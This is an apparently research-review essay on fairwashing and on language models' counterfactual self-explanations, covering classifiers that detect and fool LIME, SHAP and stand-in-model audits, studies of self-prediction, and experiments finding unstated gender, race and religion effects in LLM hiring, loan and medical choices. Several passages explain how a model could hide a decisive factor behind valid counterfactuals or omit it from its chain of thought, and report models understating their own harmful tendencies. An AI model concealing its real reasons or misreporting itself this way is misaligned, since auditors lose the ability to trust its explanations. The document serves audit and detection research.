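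When the classifier used one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first for every test case on two crime datasets and for 91% of cases on German Credit. SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but with two decoys it did so in only 67% and 71% of cases on the two crime datasets. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also departed from the biased rule on 9% to 25% of real cases, depending on the dataset. Classifiers built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, which suggests that an auditor should use more than one method.

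The attack fails if the classifier can't distinguish the auditor's inputs from real ones. A paired test that changes only a real applicant's gender is much harder to recognise than LIME's copies, which have noise in every feature. But the classifier could still recognise some paired tests. In the Adult data, for instance, changing only the sex of a married man would produce a woman listed as a husband.

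An auditor can also compare the answers it receives with decisions recorded elsewhere. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) looks for inconsistencies between two imperfect sources of the same model's decisions. On the Adult data, its test had an 80% chance of catching a company that altered answers at random across the protected group, and a 57% chance of catching one that shifted scores. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that a company that supplies the sample itself can keep drawing samples until one passes the auditor's statistical tests.

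### Stand-in models that look fairer than the original

A company can also explain a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it, such as a short list of if-then rules. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) searched for simple models that matched an unfair model's predictions in most cases but looked fairer, a practice they named fairwashing. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. On the Adult data, the simple model they chose matched the original in 90.8% of cases and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the original. Gender fell from second place to last in the ranking of features by importance.

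*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such a stand-in usually works even on people it wasn't designed for. Across four datasets, stand-ins with less than half of the original model's unfairness agreed with it on more than 81% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Agreement was about as high for people outside the group the stand-ins were fitted to, and often about as high with other models trained on the same data. Looking for a fall in agreement is therefore a poor test for fairwashing.

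Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, explain why an honest stand-in can also look too fair. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. A stand-in reproduces 95% of the approvals and wrongly approves 5% of the people refused, at the same rates for both sexes:

men: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59%

women: 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 41%

Ordinary error has shrunk the gap from 20 points to 18. They conclude that fairwashing can't be eliminated while the original model is unfair. This holds for stand-ins that make errors at equal rates in both groups, but a perfect copy would have the full 20-point gap.

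Deliberate fairwashing leaves a trace because the stand-in has to err in different directions for the two groups, for instance by approving too many women and too few men. The detector FRAUD-Detect compares error rates by group and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold. It was also tested against a company that knows the detector. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, one model had a gap of 0.214 between the groups. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a stand-in with no gap and escape detection, while with a threshold of 0.1 the smallest gap it could present was 0.107. The FRAUD-Detect paper calls this robust, but the company still hid half of the gap, and an auditor who lowers the threshold further risks accusing honest companies.

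FRAUD-Detect works because a stand-in model gets some cases wrong. Valid counterfactuals contain no such errors, so this kind of detector has nothing to compare when a lender reports only valid ones.

### What carries over to language models

The attack on counterfactual search works only if the model's designer knows the search procedure and can train the model around it. A language model that explains its own decision controls what it writes but doesn't choose its weights. Its developer shapes them and could in principle train the model to mislead a published audit. None of these experiments tried this with a language model. Slack and colleagues manipulated networks that had four layers of 200 units and took tables of numbers as input.

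The weakness of stopping early does carry over to language models. An auditor who edits a CV one phrase at a time until a model changes its hiring decision has a valid counterfactual, but no evidence that it is the smallest. A solver couldn't prove that it is, because large language models have billions of parameters and there is no agreed distance between two texts. Pal and colleagues present a network with more than 100,000 parameters as a step up in scale.

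A model's ability to detect artificial inputs may matter more. A language model could detect a clumsily edited CV without being trained to, though this might not change its decision. Changing only the name on a real CV reduces that risk and requires no search that a designer could manipulate.

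## Language models asked to write their own counterfactuals

Before a language model can choose which counterfactuals to show, it has to identify some. Unless it can run a search, it has to predict which changes to the input would change its output. Mayne and colleagues measured how well seven models do this, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

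### Large edits work and small ones usually fail

To measure how far a counterfactual overshoots, you need to know the smallest edit that changes the model's prediction, which can't be found for ordinary text. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three small datasets that contain every combination of a few features. In the income dataset, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and education. It has 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The second dataset has 1,600 houses, which differ in floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The third has 1,936 patients, who differ in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every case, so they could look up the effect of any edit and find the smallest one that changed the prediction.

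They defined validity as the share of cases in which the model's proposed edit flips its prediction. To get the distance between two cases, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is then

excess distance = distance to the proposed edit − distance to the nearest flip

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with a high school diploma, and the nearest flip is the same person with a bachelor's degree. That degree is 5 of 23 steps up the education scale, which gives a distance of 0.11. If the model proposes a 45-year-old with a doctorate instead, the distance is 0.27 and the excess distance is 0.16. This happens to be o3's average on the income data when the prompt asked only for an edit that would change its prediction. A second prompt asked for the smallest such edit and explained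 how the researchers measured distance. These are o3's results under both:

| Dataset | Valid, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

Extreme edits explain much of the perfect scores under the first prompt. When o3 had to edit a house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On the heart disease data, it proposed an extreme point in 34% of cases. Such an edit is almost certain to work, but it doesn't show which feature mattered. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals under the first prompt were the smallest edit that would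 flip the prediction.

Under the second prompt, average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 highest at 67%. On house prices, every model except o3 scored between 10% and 21%. The valid edits were close to the smallest change that would flip the prediction, but mostly because a tiny edit can only work if the case is already near the decision boundary.

These low figures somewhat overstate the models' ignorance. The prompt told the models to land just across their decision boundary. A model that knew roughly where its boundary was and aimed for it would fall short about half the time, and validity counts a near miss as a complete failure. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how far the invalid edits fell short. Still, unlucky near misses alone can't explain a validity rate of 10% or 20%, so the models with those rates regularly made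 edits that were too small.

### Why the small edits fail

Unstable decision boundaries explain little of why the models' counterfactuals are invalid. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and gave all the versions to Llama 3.3 70B. Of its invalid counterfactuals, 91.4% stayed invalid under every wording.

Another possible explanation is that the models can't calculate the distances. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was always right and two DeepSeek reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time. The other four models were right in only 58% to 72% of trials. Bad arithmetic may have contributed to those four models' failures, but it can't explain o3's.

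That leaves self-prediction, a model's ability to predict its own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-R1 70B worked on house prices, and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as though somebody else were going to judge the edited house. They then gave it a six-step plan in which it had to propose an edit, imagine seeing the edited house in a new conversation, predict its own answer, and adjust the edit, repeating this for at least five candidate edits. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits overshot slightly more than before.

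One of these traces concerns a house with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms. The model worked out that removing 500 square feet was the smallest change available, then predicted that this would bring its estimate below $1.5 million. It seems to have chosen the edit first and made the prediction fit. Thirty traces from one model on one dataset are weak evidence about language models in general, but a plausible cause is that ordinary training rewards a model for knowing about the world and never for predicting what it would say in a different conversation.

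### Better results on film reviews

Results look more encouraging in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model to label a film review as positive or negative, edit the review as little as possible to get the opposite label, and then label the edited review. In a second task, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

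With the basic prompt, the share of film reviews that flipped rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across both tasks and three kinds of prompt, the rank correlation between a model's size and its flip rate was 0.87. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

Most of that increase came from the small models. Between Qwen's 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, the flip rate rose from 92% to 94% on film reviews and fell from 95% to 94% on the sentence task. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results, but they tested no model smaller than 27 billion parameters. So the two studies agree more than they seem to. Large models usually find an edit that works but have difficulty when it must also be the smallest one.

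Kalyvas and colleagues did ask for minimal edits, and their large models still succeeded, largely because of the tasks. Any reader can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", so a model can do it without predicting its own behavior. The basic prompt even refers to "the classifier" without telling the model that it is the classifier. A high flip rate may show only that the model can tell praise from criticism. Readers have no similar agreement on which houses are worth more than $1.5 million, so a model has to predict where its own answer changes on that task.

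The measures also differ, since Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived rather than how far the edit went beyond the nearest flip. They explicitly don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits. The largest Qwen model changed 22% of the text in film reviews, when changing a single word might have been enough. In their printed example, a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging becomes one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and surprising. The edit changes every judgement in the review, much as o3 changes every feature when it proposes the largest house.

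### Self-prediction in newer models

The models in these two studies are well behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with fully enumerated data on current frontier models. Other tests of self-prediction do include recent models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each school subject when a user pushed back.

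When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behavior had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact questions raised this to 0.24. When the researchers showed them the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. So the models seem to draw on a general idea of how AI systems behave rather than on knowledge of their own tendencies.

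The frontier models' descriptions of themselves were no more accurate than those of the smaller models. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the data don't rule out a modest improvement. On an evaluation of demographic bias, the models differed a great deal from one another, so self-knowledge could have improved their answers. But there too, they did equally well whether asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

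Other evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' own explanations help predict their behaviour better than explanations written by other models, and attributes part of this to self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour. They found no advantage for a model predicting itself, since a different model learned as much from the same data.

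Blandfort and Pawar found that, on an evaluation of misuse under pressure, the models gave a constant denial when asked about themselves. Their answers therefore had almost no correlation with which situations were riskier (0.06, even with the exact questions). When the same models were asked about AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.43, so they had useful information about this kind of behaviour and left it out when the question was about them. Across the evaluations of harmful behaviour, the rates they predicted for themselves from a description were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar say that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

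A model that can run experiments doesn't need to predict its own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which an agent investigates a surprising answer by editing the prompt and running the target model again, usually for $1 to $2 per investigation. They also had one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, investigate itself. A model with this access can search for edits that flip its answers, just as a company can.

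### How much self-knowledge concealment needs

The extreme houses from o3 show that a model can give valid counterfactuals with only a rough idea of what it favours. A language model that applied the lender's rule could even hide the ten points for men without knowing about them.

The model can learn from ordinary text to treat gender as a sensitive subject, and that is enough for it to leave gender out of its explanations. If it never mentions gender, it will hide gender's effect whenever there is one. Poor self-prediction therefore limits the precision of a concealing model's explanations but doesn't stop the model from omitting a factor.

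A convincing small edit is harder to produce, because the model has to locate its threshold almost exactly. An auditor who insists on minimal counterfactuals makes the task much harder for a model that hides its reasons, but equally hard for an honest one. Even when Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, the models found it in only 14.9% of cases on average.

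The choice of distance can also keep a reason out of the explanation, as it did for the lender. In the heart disease data, a change of sex counts as much as a change of age from 30 to 80, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would mention sex only when no smaller edit changed the prediction.

### When a flip doesn't confirm the stated reason

If editing one number flips the decision under the lender's formula, that number must matter, because nothing else has changed. But an edit to a text can change the decision for a reason other than the one the model gave. Rastogi (2026) tested this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* on six open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

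Each model read a question and several short profiles, chose an answer, and then named a candidate it had ruled out and the fact missing from that candidate's profile. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. The sentence came from another film's profile and was false, but the test only required the profile to mention the director's death. An irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place, about a season of Chilean football, didn't change the model's answer. Neither sentence had any effect when Rastogi added it to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned.

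In that case the stated reason seems to have mattered, but the results across all the questions are weaker:

| What Rastogi compared | Models and options | Only the first edit moved the choice | Only the second edit moved the choice | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the named rival | Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | Yes |
| Same comparison | Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | No |
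| Same comparison | First three models, six options | 32 | 15 | No |
| Irrelevant sentence at the named rival or at an unmentioned option | First three models, six options | 36 | 9 | Yes |

The counts show how often the model switched to the option that Rastogi had edited. In the last row, the same sentence is used in both places and is unrelated to the question. The model still switched to the rival much more often than to the unmentioned option. This was the strongest result in the study (p = 0.0008 after correction for twelve comparisons), and it held up when Rastogi dropped any one of the three models. The rival may just have been the model's second choice, so that any change to it could cause a switch, but the data were too sparse to confirm this. Such switches were also rare, given that the last row covers about 550 questions.

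The first row has its own weakness, because the sentences with the missing fact read more naturally in their new place than the irrelevant ones did. Among the third of questions where the two kinds of sentence were closest in how naturally they read, the difference in that row was no longer significant.

An auditor who checks counterfactuals written in words has the same problem. Suppose a model rejects a CV and writes that it would have accepted the applicant if she had taken a management course. The auditor adds the course, and the model accepts the CV. The counterfactual is valid, but a line about a hobby in the same place might have had the same effect. In that case the decision was close, and the missing course was not the reason for the rejection. The auditor can check this with one more run, adding the hobby instead of the course.

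Some reasons can be shown to be false without editing the profile. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact. Rastogi also found that the program that read the models' answers had at first mistaken a rejected option for the chosen one in 17% of the responses that could be checked. If that error hadn't been corrected, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four. An auditor who automates thousands of validity checks also needs to test the program that reads the answers.

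### No direct test of deliberate selection

No published experiment seems to have told or trained a language model to give valid counterfactuals that avoid a named feature. One of the prompts that Kalyvas and colleagues used comes fairly close. It had the model list the words that had led to its label and then change only words on that list. Under this restriction, the largest Llama model still flipped 89% of film reviews and 87% of sentence pairs, and the largest Qwen model flipped 83% and 92%. (Kalyvas and colleagues write that this prompt lowers the flip rate, but in 11 of their 20 comparisons it did better than the basic prompt.)

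This suggests that a large model can find an edit that flips the prediction even when it is limited in what it may edit. But the models were directed to edit the words they considered most important, whereas a concealing model would have to avoid one of those words. Kalyvas and colleagues also don't report how often the models edited only the listed words.

The payoff experiments of Zhang and colleagues come closer to giving models a motive to hide their reasons. Their commercial models suppressed factors when that earned a higher payoff, but nobody asked them to leave out one factor and report the others accurately. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), a model whose loan decisions depended on a concealed fact cited only the applicant's finances as its reasons in 98.4% of cases. Valid counterfactuals cannot always hide a fact the way these reasons did. If a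 hidden fact settles every decision, no change to the applicant's finances will flip one, so any counterfactual about finances would fail when the auditor ran it. A model can therefore hide a reason behind valid counterfactuals only if other features also affect its decisions.

The heart disease data of Mayne and colleagues would be enough for a first direct test, because they include sex and the researchers already have each model's prediction for every combination of features. An experimenter could ask for counterfactuals that leave sex unchanged, then use those predictions to check how many are valid and how far they overshoot. This would show whether a model can avoid a feature on request, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

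Showing intent to deceive takes more evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study that inferred a hidden intention from lopsided errors on simple logic problems, arguing that errors can be systematic without being deceptive. Evidence of self-initiated deception must show that the prospect of misleading the recipient helps cause the model's choice, and that the aim comes from the model, not the experimenter.

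For counterfactuals, an experimenter could start with a model whose decisions depend on gender, give it no instruction to hide this, and vary only who it is told will receive the explanation. For example, she could tell the model in half of the conversations that an engineer will use the explanation to fix errors, and in the other half that a regulator will use it to decide on a fine. If gender appeared in the explanations for the engineer but not in those for the regulator, the omission could not be due to ignorance, because the model would have the same information about itself in both cases.

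## Hiring and loan decisions moved by unstated identity cues

An auditor can look for a model's unstated reasons by listing possible ones, editing the inputs to vary each one, and checking which edits change the decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure and ran it on seven language models that screened job applicants, approved loans and admitted students. They looked for attributes that shifted a model's decisions but rarely appeared as a reason in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They call any such systematic shift a "bias", whether or not it is unfair.

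### How the search works

The procedure first sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts. OpenAI's o3 reads three applications from each cluster and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the letter. o3 has no access to the tested model's decisions. For each attribute, it also writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it.

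Another model follows these instructions to write two versions of each application. A third model checks up to 100 of the pairs and keeps the attribute only if at least 75% of them differ in little besides that attribute. The tested model then makes a decision on each version.

An attribute drops out if the tested model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications or in more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision flipped. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it.

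McNemar's test then compares the two directions of flip. Let b be the number of applications that the model accepts only with the attribute, and c the number that it accepts only without it. A common form of the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Pairs with the same decision on both versions don't enter the formula. If the attribute has no effect, b and c, the numbers of flips in each direction, should be about equal. Suppose the decision flips for 90 of 1,000 applications, of which 60 are accepted only with the attribute and 30 only without it. The acceptance rate is then 3 percentage points higher with the attribute, the statistic is 9.3 and the p-value is about 0.002.

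That would be convincing if the auditor had tested only one attribute. But if she tests 100 irrelevant ones at the usual 5% level, she should expect about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of attributes tested (a Bonferroni correction). For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, 84 attributes reached this stage, so each needed a p-value below 0.0006, which the example above would not have met.

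### One sentence about religion

In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other. When it rejected the applicant, it treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. When it approved him, it wrote that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion either time. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. (Arcuschin and colleagues also mark this test as stopped early, so the number of applications may have been smaller.)

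The model could have told the rejected applicant, "With a lower debt-to-income ratio, I would have approved your loan." That would probably have been a valid counterfactual explanation, because the model approved the same finances in the other version, which suggests the application was close to the threshold. An auditor who tested the lower ratio would have confirmed the explanation without learning that religion affected the decision. This is an inference, because nobody asked the model for counterfactual explanations or ran the version with the lower ratio.

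A single pair is weak evidence, though. The models answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output partly random. Some decisions will flip by chance, and this may be one of them. The evidence that religion matters comes from the imbalance across all the pairs. Chance flips also lower the rate at which models cite religion, since religion played no part in those flips.

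Another result for the same model is less open to this objection. A 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asked for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. The model rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, citing possible fraud because the income was suspiciously high for a janitor, but approved the loan when it described him as African American, calling the same income strong. Across 1,490 applications, the approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for the minority version.

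The reported effect and p-value imply about 150 flips, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against it. If chance flips go both ways equally often, about 60 of the 150 are due to chance and 90 to ethnicity. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped cases, so chance flips alone can't explain why it cited ethnicity so rarely.

### Which way the decisions moved

All the unstated gender effects favoured women, and all the unstated effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities:

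| Task | Applications | Models with a gender effect | Size (points) | Models with an effect of race, ethnicity or religion | Size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

Leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast, Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 findings in favour of women, 21 in favour of racial or ethnic minorities and none in the opposite direction. These totals overstate the evidence because the procedure often tests one trait in several ways, such as by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another. The 22 gender findings come from 12 combinations of model and task, and the 21 on race or ethnicity come from 10. The pattern is still very consistent. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have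 overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence of this.

A third of the reported effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, which seems to contradict their significance. But the intervals are wider than they need to be, because the formula used to calculate them is meant for two separate groups and ignores the pairing.

The search also found attributes less related to identity. In loan decisions, both of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, and both, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured flawless English. A model missing from the table's counts may still show the effect. In most such cases, the procedure dropped the attribute because the model cited it too often.

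### When a model names the trait

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast talked about demographics far more than the other models. In university admissions, it brought up race in 67.5% of its responses to unedited applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. It wrote, for example, that an applicant called Shanice probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, which "adds diversity value". Of the 30 attributes that moved at least one other model's decisions without being stated, only three did the same with Grok. Grok mentioned 10 of the other 27 too often for them to count as unstated, and the remaining 17 had no significant effect. Its openness therefore explains only part of its good record.

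In loan decisions, Grok mentioned demographics but called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as citing the attribute. If a model does this often enough, they drop the attribute from consideration, even if it affects the decisions. This rule doesn't suit an auditor concerned with concealment, because a false denial that race affected decisions misleads her more than silence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), which examines how models score the reliability of reports from people of different races, quotes a model's statement that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession". An auditor should check such a statement against that model's scores instead of counting it as disclosure.

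### Biases planted on purpose

To test how well the procedure detects hidden reasons, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to base loan decisions on each of 20 attributes. For each attribute, they told the model to approve every applicant in one group and reject every applicant in the other, for instance to approve women and reject men. They tested each attribute in both directions, once telling the model to state the bias and once telling it to hide it. When they told it to hide the bias, they forbade even synonyms for the attribute and told it to justify every decision with standard financial factors.

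The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%) and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because the program that looks for citations wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the attribute. It also filtered out all 40 open biases, so its overall accuracy over the 80 cases was 92.5%.

The test also shows that a fairly small open model can follow an instruction to leave a reason out of its chain of thought. But the 85% applies to easy cases. The attributes came from the list o3 had already proposed, so the test didn't measure whether the procedure would have come up with them. And an instruction to "always" approve or reject is a much stronger bias than a shift of 2 to 6 points.

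### What the search can miss

The list of attributes depends on what one model proposes after reading 30 applications. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, they found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice. An auditor can add her own attributes, but the procedure can't find a reason that neither she nor the model has suggested. It can also miss small effects, since with 1,600 pairs and a strict correction it reliably detects only shifts of at least 4 to 5 points.

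McNemar's test also misses the effect of an attribute that helps some applicants and hurts equally many others, because b and c are then equal. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far individual answers moved in either direction. Information about race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 logits on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. Part of that shift may come from the change in wording, but an average over groups can still hide large effects on individuals.

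Edits can also change more than they should. In the hiring task, an edit to one attribute, the prestige of the applicant's school, gave one CV a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. The quality check caught this and removed 42% of all proposed attributes, but it is not perfect. On a five-point scale, a human rater's scores were within one point of the checking model's in only 80% of cases.

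Changing only an identity cue can still produce an unusual applicant, such as the Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation in the religion case. *PopResume* (2026) argues that inserting demographic details by hand breaks the natural links between a trait and the rest of a CV. Pairs of applications that differ only in the cue show that it affects the decision, but not how much of the disparity among real applicants comes from the cue rather than from everything that tends to go with it.

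### Cues chosen by hand

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found unstated effects of race and gender using cues they chose themselves. They put names and pronouns on real CVs to suggest that candidates were Black or White and female or male, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple setting, this nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. When they added a description of Meta's company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 points more often than White ones.

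The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Cutting the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

For Claude 4 Sonnet, Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning on 63 CVs for which the candidate's demographics had flipped the decision. It never acknowledged race or gender. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV. It described her government experience as transferable and his as a poor fit for a modern technology company. (The two differ in both race and gender, so this pair can't show which cue mattered.)

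Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller gaps with the same set of CVs, about 3 to 5 points. They attribute this to the chain of thought that every model in their study had to write. Their method also excludes any effect that a model often mentions.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. While a network reads a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction u for race (scaled to length 1). They then replaced each activation v with

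v − (v·u − m)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the race direction and m is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, all candidates sit at the midpoint. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. This is stronger evidence than a flip that the models were using race itself, but an auditor needs the model's weights to collect it.

### Proxies for identity

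Removing names from a CV doesn't remove every identity cue. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised CVs that linked the candidate either to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or to Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. They seem to have inferred race from the college, not just responded to its prestige, because the race direction u, which came from a different set of texts, also shrank this gap.

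In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied such proxies in Singapore. They took 100 CVs without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Models could identify the ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Without the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for recognising ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

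Across 18 models, the versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did best, while those associated with Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. So the tilt towards minorities and women in the American-style tests doesn't hold generally. Some activities may also indicate skill, as a robotics club does for an engineer. But when only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a language. Asking for a short explanation before the decision didn't reliably reduce the disparities.

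A selective explanation can sound frank if it cites a proxy for the unstated trait. A model could tell an Indian applicant, "I would have ranked you higher if you had listed Mandarin instead of Tamil." This counterfactual might be valid, and an auditor might take it for a remark about language skills. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't recognise a proxy as a mention of the trait it stands for. They would report ethnicity as unstated here, even though the model had named the words that changed its ranking.

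QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers in hiring may be an example of an unstated identity cue affecting decisions. In a follow-up on four other models with 200 CVs each, fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 percentage points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0. This pattern fits a reaction to ethnicity better than a general preference for language skills, but none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

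### Newer models and medical advice

Some newer models show no such effect in simple tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in names that suggested race. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often. All the later models either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender. If a cue has no effect on a model's decisions, leaving it out of an explanation hides nothing. But the prompts were short and the models answered with a single word. The models Karvonen and Marks studied also passed simple tests of this kind before the researchers added more context.

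In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models to choose one of five fictional family doctors and give a brief reason. They randomly varied the doctors' ratings, fees and other details, and signalled gender and ethnicity through names. Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of being chosen by 31.4 percentage points. A female name added 2.5 points, and Hispanic, South Asian and Black names added 1.3 to 2.9 points over White ones. Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the stated reasons.

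Because ratings matter so much, a selective explanation is easy to give here. The counterfactual "I would have chosen him if his rating had been 4.7" will often be valid, even when a different name would also have changed the choice.

The result has two weaknesses. Choices also varied between names meant to signal the same group, so some of the effect may come from particular names rather than the group they signal. Six of the seven models were small open models, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini. In an exploratory run on 50 sets of doctors, four Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, also chose women more often than men (22–24% against 16–19%), but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

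In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested both the effect of identity cues and the models' own counterfactuals. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions, and adding a sentence about the patient's race and sex changed 20.3% of the answers. This figure probably overstates bias, because the added sentence also gave many patients a default age of 45, even in a question about a newborn, and the study doesn't separate the sentence's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

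The researchers asked the same models for a small, realistic change to the case that would make another answer correct, and only 25.3% of the attempts were valid. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini proposed changing a 24-year-old man with bowel disease to a woman, but its answer stayed the same. Models can therefore cite identity traits that don't affect their answers, in addition to omitting traits that do.

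### Omission or concealment

None of these studies shows that a model deliberately hid an identity cue of its own accord. Arcuschin and colleagues say that the gap between decisions and stated reasons undermines oversight whether or not it is deliberate. The models may also have little to report in most cases, because the average effect is small. If a female name adds 2.5 points to a doctor's chances, gender decides few of the choices, and a truthful model would seldom mention it. But a mention rate of 0.03% is low enough to suggest that the models leave gender out even when it affects the choice.

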